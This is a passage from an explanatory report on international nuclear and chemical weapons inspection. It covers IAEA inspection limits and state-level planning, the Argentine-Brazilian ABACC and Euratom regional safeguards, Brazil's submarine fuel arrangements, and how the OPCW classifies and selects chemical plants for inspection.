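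Cochran and Paine have the stronger argument on physics. The IAEA's definition refers to an amount from which a bomb "cannot be excluded", and a bomb made from 6 kilograms exploded in 1945. The case for 8 kilograms depends on cost. If an inspectorate with a fixed budget adopted the smaller figure everywhere, it would have to accept a lower probability of detection, and it might end up doing much the same work as before with more accurate figures.

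### The limits on routine inspection

Governments that were about to accept IAEA inspections in 1971 wanted to know the most inspection their industries would face. *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the IAEA's model agreement known as INFCIRC/153, therefore sets a yearly maximum on how much the IAEA may inspect each type of plant.

The agreement measures inspection in person-days. One inspector with access to a plant for any part of a day, up to eight hours, counts as one person-day, and 300 person-days make a person-year. The agreement measures material in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the agreement multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective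 kilograms (1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04), and a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810. Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one effective kilogram.

In the formulas below, E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger.

| Type of site | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
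| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

The square root has the largest effect at the plants where a diversion would be most dangerous. A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive at most 30 × √400, or 600, person-days of inspection. One with 10,000 effective kilograms can receive at most 30 × √10,000, or 3,000. The second plant has 25 times as much plutonium but a maximum only five times as high, so the maximum per effective kilogram falls from 1.5 person-days to 0.3.

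It makes some sense for the ceiling to rise more slowly than the amount of material. A plant ten times larger does not have ten times as many gates, and inspectors can use one set of cameras and one set of accounts for all of it. Three thousand person-days also allow eight inspectors to be at the larger plant every day of the year, and INFCIRC/153 permits continuous inspection at the largest plutonium plants. But a bomb needs the same 8 kilograms of plutonium whatever the size of the plant. If both plants kept their plutonium in one-kilogram containers, inspectors would need to check about 100 at the smaller plant and 2,500 at the larger for the same 90 per cent chance of detecting that 8 kilograms were missing. Measurement error also grows with throughput. The ceiling therefore rises more slowly than the difficulty of inspection, and inspectors at very large plants depend heavily on unattended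 instruments.

Small plants, by contrast, can be inspected heavily relative to the material they hold. The ceiling on inspection is set at a minimum of 450 person-days for every plutonium plant between 5 and 225 effective kilograms, so a plant that holds 10 kilograms, barely more than a bomb's worth, can receive up to 45 person-days per kilogram. The negotiators evidently wanted even small plutonium plants to be open to close inspection.

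For ordinary fuel factories and other plants with low-enriched uranium, the ceiling rises in a straight line with the number of effective kilograms. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year at 4 per cent enrichment handles 1,600 effective kilograms and may receive up to 740 person-days of inspection a year. A plutonium plant with the same number of effective kilograms could receive up to 1,200, because its ceiling follows the square-root rule. The fuel factory's ceiling would be the higher of the two only above about 5,100 effective kilograms, which at 4 per cent enrichment means more than 3,000 tonnes of fuel a year.

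Notice periods follow a similar division. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere.

These are limits, and actual inspection is usually lighter. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. In deciding how much to inspect within the limits, the agency considers the form of the material, the quality of the state's own accounting, the make-up of its nuclear industry, its nuclear trade with other countries, and advances in inspection methods. A state with good accounting can therefore receive fewer inspections. A government that thinks inspectors are concentrating too much on particular plants can ask for consultations.

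In 2024, inspectors spent 61 person-days at three large plants in France, a nuclear-weapon state. A single small plutonium plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state could receive more than seven times as many.

### States with almost nothing to inspect

Most countries have no reactor or fuel plant. Their nuclear material may amount to a few sources in a university or a hospital, so monthly accounting would be pointless for both the government and the IAEA. The IAEA has offered these countries small quantities protocols since 1971.

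The IAEA standardised the text of the original version in 1974. To qualify, a state had to have little or no nuclear material and none inside a nuclear facility, but it could still have up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is a full significant quantity. The larger weakness was that the text also suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. The agency had to accept a government's word that it qualified, because it no longer had the powers it needed to check.

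The IAEA's board changed the standard text in 2005. As the IAEA explains on its page about safeguards agreements, the revised protocol keeps the main provisions on reporting and inspection in operation. A state must tell the agency what material it has, and inspectors may go and look. The board also closed the protocol to states that have a nuclear facility or plan to build one. It could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so it had to ask them to agree to the change.

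Twenty years later, most states had agreed to the revised text. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 86 states with the revised text and 13 with the original in mid-2025. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had switched in the preceding twelve months. A government that keeps the original text gets no yearly conclusion from the IAEA, which might embarrass it, but it faces no other penalty.

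Saudi Arabia's case worried other governments most. It signed an original-text protocol in 2005, a few months before the board's decision, and later began to build a small research reactor in Riyadh while planning a nuclear power programme. Under the original text, it kept its exemption as long as no nuclear material entered the reactor. A country with money and large nuclear plans had the same light duties as a small island state. Saudi Arabia gave up the protocol in the year to June 2025, so its comprehensive agreement now applies in full.

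The exemption depended on how much nuclear material a state held, which can stay near zero for years while the state trains engineers, signs contracts and starts building. The 2005 revision made it depend on the state's plans as well, but only for states that accepted the change.

### Planning for the state as a whole

For decades the IAEA planned inspection plant by plant. Between 1988 and 1995 it wrote the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the checks for each type of plant according to the kind and amount of material there. The Criteria assumed that any state might have the hidden plants it needed to finish a bomb. A reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry therefore received much the same inspection as an identical reactor in a country with many plutonium chemists working in its laboratories.

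This was even-handed, but it ignored most of what the IAEA knew about a country. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the agency began to consider each state's nuclear activities together. It called this approach the state-level concept in its safeguards report for 2004. The agency first applied it to states that already had the broader conclusion, and in 2011 began to extend it to others.

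Planning now starts with an acquisition path analysis, in which IAEA staff identify every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal. One route might begin with diverted spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Staff then estimate how long each route would take the state and sort the routes into three classes: those it could complete within two years, those that would take it up to five, and those that would take longer still.

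The IAEA aims for a higher probability of detection when the route is shorter or the material is more sensitive. Staff set a target for each step on the route and choose inspections, cameras, satellite images or other measures to meet it. Two states with identical reactors can now receive different amounts of inspection if one could separate plutonium within months and the other would first have to learn how.

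Apart from the route analysis, staff may take account of six factors about a state, and no others:

- its type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion that the IAEA last drew
- its nuclear industry and technical skills
- the quality of its national accounting system
- whether particular measures, such as surprise visits or remote cameras, are possible there
- how well it cooperates, for example by reporting on time
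- the IAEA's past experience of working there

The IAEA revised the method in 2024 to make it more consistent. Experts from thirteen countries and the European Commission helped define a standard hypothetical secret plant, with fixed times for processing a significant quantity, so that staff would estimate routes the same way for every state. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised procedure to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell for almost all of them and rose slightly for a few. The main effect was to move inspection effort from one part of a country's nuclear industry to another.

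### Russia's objection

Russia has led the opposition to the state-level concept since 2012. Under the Criteria, a government could predict its inspections from the plants it had. Russian diplomats argued that letting IAEA staff set a separate level of inspection for each country could allow political bias. They said staff might trust intelligence that one government supplied about a rival, or inspect a state more heavily because powerful members disliked it. Russia wanted inspections to be based on objective technical facts, and it complained that the staff had introduced the concept without proper approval from member governments.

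The IAEA answered with a report to its board in 2013 and a much longer one the following year (IAEA 2014), in which it clarified the concept and promised to keep the board informed. It maintained that the concept gave the agency no new rights and states no new duties, and it limited itself to the six factors. According to the glossary, acquisition path analysis assesses only what a state could do, not whether it *intends* to build a bomb. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, has since welcomed the clarifications. In its 2025 report, the agency describes the result as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination".

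That reply is convincing about the route analysis, because the steps are technical and the times are standardised, and Russian experts helped to standardise them. It is weaker on the last two factors. Someone has to judge how cooperative a state has been, and staff may record a government as difficult for contesting the IAEA's legal demands when it believes it has the right to do so. Each state's plan is also an internal IAEA document. The agency consults a state about its own inspections, but Brazil cannot compare its plan with Argentina's to see whether staff have treated them alike. Publishing how each factor changes the number of inspections would answer Russia better than further assurances, but it would also help a government work out where inspectors are least likely to look.

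The dispute barely affects inspections in Russia, where the IAEA had only one storage site under safeguards in 2024. The agency has not yet decided whether to apply the revised procedure to the nuclear-weapon states. It will next apply the procedure to states that have an Additional Protocol without the broader conclusion, and to states with no protocol. Some of these governments have much worse relations with the agency than the first 45, so bias will be a more serious question for them.

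### What the IAEA has to work with

Money limits inspection at least as much as any formula does. The IAEA acknowledges that it had to fit the revised state-level procedure within its existing resources, which helps explain why the new plans rarely called for more visits. In the early 2020s, its safeguards work had a regular budget of roughly €150 million a year and a few hundred inspectors. More than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards, so the agency had at most about €750 a year for each significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb.

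The IAEA can inspect that much material partly because most of it is in spent fuel, which is heavy, radioactive and easy to film. According to Xinhua, the IAEA's totals for 2025 were nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in operation, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It acquired almost as many satellite images that year as it made verification visits.

Visits fell slightly, from more than 3,150 in 2024 to nearly 3,000 in 2025, while the amount of material grew. The drop is probably due in part to inspectors having no access to most Iranian sites from June. In the IAEA's announcement of its 2024 results, its head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, noted that the material and the number of facilities under safeguards continued to grow, and that the workload would grow further as more countries turned to nuclear power.

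## Can neighbouring states inspect one another instead?

Other inspectors could reduce the IAEA's workload by taking on part of it, as they already do in two regions. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency, and Euratom inspects civilian nuclear plants across the European Union. Article III of the NPT allows for such arrangements by letting non-nuclear-weapon states make their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The IAEA still carries out its own inspections in both regions.

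### Two rivals open their plants

Argentina and Brazil had planned independent nuclear industries since the 1940s. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge write that each doubted that the other's programme was peaceful, while the two competed for influence in the region. Both stayed out of the NPT and let the IAEA inspect only particular items, mostly imported ones. Each also built an enrichment plant in secret. Argentina announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it too had enriched uranium. Each government told the other before it told the public.

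Civilian presidents had by then replaced the generals in both countries. From 1985 they signed a series of joint nuclear declarations and began visiting each other's sensitive plants. Brazil's president, José Sarney, went to Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's, Raúl Alfonsín, went to the Brazilian navy's enrichment site at Aramar in 1988. The visits included no measurements, but they made it much harder for either military to argue that the other country must never see inside its plants.

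Formal reciprocal inspections soon followed. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International dates their start to November 1990, when the presidents agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 the two governments signed a bilateral agreement to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They gave up all nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones for digging canals or mines, which both had earlier claimed a right to carry out. They kept the right to power ships with nuclear reactors. The agreement also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the common system.

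The bilateral agreement took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day both governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that put all the nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards as well. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both had accepted full inspection years before the treaty required it. Brazil did not need a new safeguards agreement when it joined. In the IAEA's *An agreement by exchange of letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil*, Brazil and the agency confirmed that the four-party agreement was sufficient.

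### Argentines inspect Brazil, Brazilians inspect Argentina

ABACC has no full-time inspectors. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each government nominates people who work in its own nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Inspectors from each country inspect plants in the other. A fuel engineer from Buenos Aires may spend a week checking a Brazilian fuel factory and then go back to their usual job.

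The two countries share control equally. Each appoints two of the four members of the governing commission and six of the twelve members of the secretariat. The secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap posts every year. The organisation also has eleven support staff.

In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors on its list and carried out 119 inspections. It covered 75 facilities holding 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, about 2 per cent of the amount under IAEA safeguards worldwide. It is still recruiting, and ten new Argentine inspectors took its general course in October 2026.

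Equal control has not led to equal amounts of inspection. The rules are the same for both countries, but the amount of inspection depends on the facilities each has. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors spent 387 person-days at Brazil's 25 facilities and 156 at Argentina's 50, or about fifteen days per facility in Brazil and three in Argentina. Part of the difference was temporary, because inspectors were at Brazil's Angra 2 power reactor almost continuously from April to September while its operator moved spent fuel into a dry store. Argentina also has many more laboratories and small stores, which need little inspection. Brazil received 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections, probably because of its enrichment plants, where a surprise visit has the best chance of catching an operator who is enriching uranium further than declared.

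### What the IAEA still does in Argentina and Brazil

Under the four-party agreement, ABACC does much of what a national accounting authority does elsewhere. It collects design information and operators' records, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports. It also sends the IAEA a report on every inspection it makes under the agreement. The IAEA must take ABACC's inspections into account when deciding the number, length and intensity of its own, and both agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication.

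The IAEA's *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) nevertheless requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. The IAEA examines each plant's design itself and keeps its own inventory of the material. A protocol to the agreement refers to the need for each agency "to reach its own independent conclusions".

The sampling procedure shows how the two agencies can work together and still do this. Suppose they want to check 26 of the 100 plutonium containers in the earlier example. They choose the 26 at random and both take samples from them on the same visit, so the operator has to open each container only once. Each agency can then have its own sample analysed. The agencies also share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024, and both agencies use many of the same systems.

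ABACC cannot protect either country from an adverse finding by the IAEA. If the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, its board can report this to the UN Security Council, even if ABACC is satisfied. The agreement lets a panel of five arbitrators settle most disputes, but not disputes about such a finding.

### Euratom's power over companies

Euratom is older than the NPT. Six western European governments signed its founding treaty in 1957, mainly to develop nuclear power together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, employs Euratom's inspectors as permanent officials.

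Euratom deals directly with companies, while IAEA agreements impose duties on governments. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) requires a nuclear operator to declare the basic technical characteristics of its installation and any later changes, describe the site, submit a programme of activities and keep accounts of its material. The Commission can also set particular safeguards requirements for an installation.

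The Euratom Treaty gives inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people that deal with nuclear material under its safeguards. A government may send an official to accompany them, but the official must not delay them. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, who must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself.

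The Commission can also punish companies, with penalties ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of their nuclear material. In 1990, it put a German fuel manufacturer in Lingen under outside administration for four months after the company had exported nuclear material without declaring it. The IAEA has no comparable power over companies and would have had to take up the matter with the German government.

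These rules apply to civilian material in both France and Germany. The enrichment plants at Gronau in Germany and Georges Besse in France must both keep Euratom accounts and admit Euratom inspectors, although the IAEA must safeguard Gronau and can choose whether to select Georges Besse. Euratom therefore covers civilian industry much more equally than the NPT does.

This equality does not extend to military material, which is outside Euratom's safeguards. Euratom's inspectors check whether nuclear material goes to the use that its holder has declared, while the IAEA's inspectors check whether it is diverted to nuclear weapons. The Euratom Treaty does not forbid nuclear weapons, but Germany has promised under the NPT not to make any, so the two checks are nearly equivalent there.

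### The partnership of 1992

Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members signed a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/193) in 1973. It took effect in 1977, after West Germany and Italy belatedly ratified the NPT. Euratom collects the operators' accounts and passes them to the IAEA. Under the agreement, IAEA inspectors were to do much of their work by observing Euratom's inspectors and to carry out their own checks where observation was not enough.

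The two agencies often had inspectors in the same plant doing similar work, or one observing the other, which was a poor use of trained people. In April 1992 they agreed on a New Partnership Approach, based on "one job, one person". If a task needed one inspector, either agency could supply one and both could use the results. At a fuel factory, for example, one inspector could audit the accounts while another measured fuel rods. The agencies also agreed to share instruments and laboratories and to train inspectors together. The IAEA's inspection effort in these countries then fell substantially.

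The IAEA still had to plan what evidence it needed, check the quality of the shared measurements and evaluate the results itself. When it uses someone else's camera, it needs a way to confirm that nobody has altered the pictures. Governments in Asia and Africa have no say in running Euratom or ABACC, and they rely on the IAEA's conclusion for assurance about both regions. If the IAEA just repeated a regional agency's conclusion, those governments would have to trust inspectors who work for the states being inspected.

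| | Argentina and Brazil | EU non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors | Part-time, from the other country's nuclear industry | Permanent European Commission officials |
| Agreement with the IAEA in force | 1994 | 1977 |
| Who compiles the accounts | ABACC | Euratom |
| What the IAEA does itself | Own measurements, design examination and conclusion | Quality checks on shared work, own inspections and conclusion |
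| Additional Protocol | None in force in 2024 | In force since 2004 |

### Is ABACC equivalent to an Additional Protocol?

Brazil often cites a 2011 Nuclear Suppliers Group rule on enrichment and reprocessing technology when it argues that regional inspection can replace further outside inspection. Under the rule, a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board can temporarily take the place of an Additional Protocol. The group wrote the rule with Argentina and Brazil in mind, though it does not name ABACC. Both countries belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so the rule needed their agreement.

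Brazil reads the rule as recognising that the four-party agreement offers guarantees equivalent to the protocol's. Under the rule, the agreement does give the same access to a particular market, "pending" a protocol, but an export rule cannot authorise inspectors to enter a building. ABACC's system covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The protocol also covers workshops that make centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) and research that uses no nuclear material. ABACC took 56 environmental samples in 2024. These could reveal undeclared enrichment at a plant its inspectors already visit, but they are much less likely to reveal a plant that nobody has told the inspectors about.

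The IAEA's conclusions reflect this. It has given the broader conclusion to Germany and many other EU members that accept both Euratom inspection and the protocol. In 2024, it could vouch only for declared material in Argentina and Brazil. The suppliers' rule was a reasonable diplomatic compromise, but it is not evidence that the two arrangements detect secret work equally well.

### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

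In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA disagreed over how much inspectors could see at Resende, a declared enrichment plant that was preparing to start. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges, but Brazil had put panels around them. Brazil said that its engineers had developed a valuable design and that inspectors had accepted similar screens at the navy's plants in Aramar.

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges, by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. A thousand kilograms of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant makes 100 kilograms of fuel-grade uranium at 4 per cent from this, the fuel contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235. The other 3.1 kilograms should be in the 900 kilograms of waste, at a concentration of about 0.34 per cent. If the waste contains clearly less than that, inspectors have reason to suspect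 that the plant made more enriched uranium than it declared.

This calculation fails if the operator brings in undeclared uranium and secretly removes the product, because the declared figures would still balance. Seeing the machines and pipes helps inspectors estimate how much the plant could produce and look for extra connections. Under a compromise reached in late 2004, Brazil let the IAEA see pipes, valves and connections but kept the centrifuges largely covered.

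ABACC could not have settled this alone, because Brazil also needed the IAEA to accept the inspection arrangements. Sending Argentine inspectors instead would not have removed the commercial worry, since Argentina has its own enrichment industry. A centrifuge's owner may be especially reluctant to show it to a neighbouring state's engineers because they are well qualified to understand it.

The two agencies have since worked together at the plant. In December 2025, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. ABACC has also developed a safer way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive compound that goes through centrifuges. An inspector traps it in small alumina pellets instead of carrying it away as a gas. ABACC first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024.

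### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil wants to build a conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarine, and to make the reactor and its fuel at home. According to Kassenova, Florentino and Spektor, it already mines, converts and enriches uranium, and plans to produce naval fuel on an industrial scale. The bilateral agreement permits this. But inspectors need a way to be sure that the fuel stays in naval use when the navy considers parts of the reactor and submarine secret.

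Article 13 of the four-party agreement provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material powers a submarine or a prototype reactor. This differs slightly from the IAEA's standard model, under which ordinary safeguards do not apply to material in such use. Brazil must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and what it consists of, and promise not to use it for explosives. The arrangement must not give the IAEA classified knowledge of the military activity or require the agency to approve that activity. Ordinary safeguards resume when the material goes back to other nuclear work.

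Brazil raised the subject with the IAEA in December 2021 and proposed procedures in May 2022. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency visited the relevant sites that autumn and presented its own proposal, designed to protect secrets while confirming that nobody diverts the fuel. Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. In September 2024, Brazil supplied updated plans of the prototype reactor it is building on land, and inspectors tested a procedure for checking the reactor's construction without seeing its secret parts.

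ABACC has taken part throughout, joining the meetings, passing on Brazil's information and inspecting the prototype alongside the IAEA. But under Article 13 the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA, whose director general will send it to the agency's board. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the board from its Permanent Mission in Vienna, Australia insisted that the IAEA's staff must remain the independent technical authority and opposed any parallel political process. Australia has an interest here because it is negotiating terms for its own submarines.

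The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2025) told the board in November 2025 that the technical talks had accelerated. The terms apparently remained unsettled in 2026. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the submarine will be thirteen years late and that the navy wants another US$194 million a year. The delay gives negotiators some extra time, but the land-based prototype will need fuel before the submarine does.

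Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the Brazilian, Australian and South Korean submarine programmes will all exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. Brazil's programme is less worrying in one respect, because Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium and ABACC and the IAEA already safeguard its fuel plants. But a second inspectorate helps little if neither is allowed to look inside the submarine. The arrangement will have to let inspectors confirm that the fuel removed from the submarine, possibly many years after loading, is the same fuel that was put in.

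### What made neighbour inspection possible

Argentina and Brazil had roughly comparable nuclear industries, so each could learn something from inspecting the other and could supply engineers who knew what a fuel plant should look like. Neither had nuclear weapons to hide. Their civilian governments wanted to end an expensive rivalry, and they had spent five years exchanging declarations and visits before inspections began. It was also difficult to buy advanced nuclear technology from foreign suppliers without accepting full safeguards, which gave both countries another reason to allow inspections.

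Euratom had different advantages. Its members were already building common institutions, with courts that could enforce the rules against companies. The United States, their main early supplier of enriched uranium, accepted Euratom's inspections in place of its own. Euratom's inspectors were therefore experienced by the time the IAEA began inspecting under the NPT.

In a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, North and South Korea promised not to make nuclear weapons and agreed to inspect each other. They set up a joint commission, much as Argentina and Brazil had done. But the two sides could not agree on which sites to open, particularly military bases, and the commission never carried out an inspection. The two governments were still preparing for war with each other, so each could see the other's inspectors as spies. Neighbouring states evidently need a good deal of political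 trust before mutual inspection can build more of it.

### Could neighbours cover for each other?

Neighbouring states that trust each other may inspect each other too leniently. During the NPT negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspection would amount to West Germany's allies inspecting it. The same objection applies, perhaps more strongly, to ABACC. Argentina and Brazil, which jointly run the agency, both resisted outside pressure on their nuclear programmes for decades. Its inspectors work for the nuclear industry and know that inspectors from the other country will visit their own plants. An Argentine inspector might be lenient at Brazil's Resende plant in the hope that Brazilian inspectors will be lenient at Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant.

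ABACC's rules reduce this risk somewhat. Argentina's nuclear regulator states, in a notice published as ENULA's *32 aniversario de la agencia brasileno argentina de contabilidad y control* (2023), that inspectors answer only to ABACC while on duty. The two countries also still have reasons to watch each other. If Brazil built a bomb, Argentina would be among the countries most directly affected, so its government would take a large risk by helping to hide one.

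The IAEA's presence is a better answer to the possibility of collusion between Argentina and Brazil. To conceal a diversion from a declared plant, the two governments would have to deceive IAEA inspectors who take their own samples from randomly chosen containers, and their false accounts would have to match the IAEA's inventory. This is a strong safeguard for declared material. It is considerably weaker against an undeclared plant that both governments had agreed to hide, because without an Additional Protocol the IAEA has fewer ways to look for one. Nothing suggests that Argentina and Brazil have made such an agreement, but ABACC alone could not prove to a third country that they haven't.

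## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention decide which plants to inspect?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, how much inspection a civilian plant can expect depends mainly on what it makes and in what quantity. The same rules cover civilian industry in every member state. Parties that declared chemical weapons had to accept the heaviest inspection. This is nearly the opposite of the NPT, which puts the lightest inspection duties on the five nuclear-weapon states.

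No international inspector enters Britain's nuclear warhead factories, but the OPCW regularly sends inspectors to Porton Down, the military laboratory where British scientists make small amounts of chemical agents to test protective equipment. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records 23 inspections of British facilities of this kind since 1997. Inspectors also made 30 visits to former chemical weapons plants in Britain before the OPCW stopped checking them in 2014.

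### Possessors pay

Eight states have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. They had to list their weapons and destroy them under the watch of OPCW inspectors, who were normally present around the clock while a destruction plant was running. Governments also had to declare former weapons factories in detail, even those that had stood idle for decades. Under the rules in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a government must give each factory's location, down to the building number, and name every company that has operated it since the start of 1946.

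A state with chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. Under Articles IV and V of the convention, it must also pay for the inspectors who verify the work, unless the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, decides otherwise. A country that never had chemical weapons therefore does not have to pay for inspectors to watch Russia destroy its stockpile. The IAEA has no similar rule for nuclear safeguards, which it funds mostly from its members' regular contributions.

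The OPCW now receives little money from charging possessors for inspections, because in July 2023 the United States finished destroying the last large stockpile declared by any party. In its budget decision for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) expected €247,835 from possessors in 2026, about 0.3 per cent of a budget of €82.9 million, and €187,155 in 2027. Some states still owed money for earlier inspections, and the OPCW urged them to pay immediately. Charging possessors leaves an inspectorate waiting for money from the governments it has to watch most closely, though the arrangement seems fair.

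### Four classes of industrial site

The rules for civilian industry are in the convention's Verification Annex. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes are as binding as the articles, so OPCW staff cannot change a threshold on their own.

Schedule 1 lists chemical warfare agents and some of their closest ingredients, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, although armies have used some of them as weapons. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

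The fourth class, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), consists of sites that make organic chemicals not listed in any schedule. They matter because some of their equipment could also make chemical weapons. A pesticide factory, for example, may be able to produce a nerve agent in the same reactors. The annex puts special emphasis on "PSF" chemicals, which contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because the main nerve agents and mustard gas all contain at least one of these elements. It exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives.

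The thresholds in the table are yearly amounts. The frequencies for Schedules 1 and 2 are British averages from the UK government's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The worldwide totals are from *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a presentation by OPCW officials Gulay and Forman (2015).

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol (an ingredient of mustard gas and of inks), BZ | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Many makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics |
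| Declaration threshold | 100 g at medical and research laboratories, any amount at other facilities | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant |
| Inspection threshold | Every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical at one plant |
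| Frequency | Every 2–3 years | Every 3–4 years | Random selection | Weighted random selection |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
| Longest inspection | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly limit | No fixed number | Two per site | Two per site, and a limit for each state | Two per site, and the same state limit |
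| Inspections planned for 2015 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 |

Governments must declare some sites that are too small for routine inspection. For example, a site whose only organic product is 100 tonnes a year of a sulphur compound must be declared but is below the inspection threshold.

In 2015, 70 per cent of the planned inspections were at OCPFs, the class whose products are generally the least dangerous, because there are far more of these sites. Gulay and Forman counted 4,278 that were open to inspection, so the 169 planned inspections would reach about 4 per cent of them. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site once in 25 years, while they visit Britain's Schedule 1 facility every two or three years.

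An OCPF inspection is also fairly light. Two to four inspectors usually come, and the company may spend up to three hours briefing them about its site. The UK government advises companies to brief them well, because inspectors arrive knowing little about how a site works. The inspectors then visit the plants that make the declared chemicals, mainly to confirm that nobody is producing a Schedule 1 chemical there. The host government can limit what the inspectors see in order to protect secrets. They need its agreement to look at records or enter other parts of the site, but they may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

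### Scoring a site

The treaty's rules for OCPFs, reproduced in the US government's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, require the OPCW to choose these sites at random but to weight the draw by three factors: an equitable geographical spread, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member governments. The OPCW has formulas for the first two. It has never used governments' proposals, because its members have not agreed how to make them.

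The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the selection method in full. It begins by giving each site a relevance score called A15:

A15 = N<sup>1.5</sup> × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals.
- M is 3 if the site produces between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it produces less or more than that.
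- G depends on the main products. It is 7 for groups that include medicines and pesticides, 3 for groups that include plastics, and 1 for groups that include dyes and soap.
- P is 7 if the site has at least one PSF plant, and 1 if it has none.
- A is 1 if the site has had no inspection in the past ten years. Otherwise it is the number of years since the last inspection, divided by ten.

Suppose a pesticide site has four plants, including one PSF plant, makes 5,000 tonnes a year and has never been inspected. Its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or 1,176. If inspectors had visited it two years earlier, its score would be about 235. A site with one plant that makes 50,000 tonnes of industrial alcohol a year scores 1.

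The largest producers get the lower value of M because their plants would be difficult to convert to making something else. A plant that makes tens of thousands of tonnes of a single product usually runs continuously on equipment built for that product. Medium-sized plants more often work in batches and switch between products, which a government making a nerve agent in secret would also want to do.

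The two ambassadors who led the consultations before the 2011 revision had recommended better targeting of inspections without more reporting. The score uses only information that governments already declare, so the OPCW cannot use it to distinguish a plant with corrosion-resistant reactors and special ventilation, both useful for making nerve agents, from an ordinary plant with similar products.

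### How the draw works

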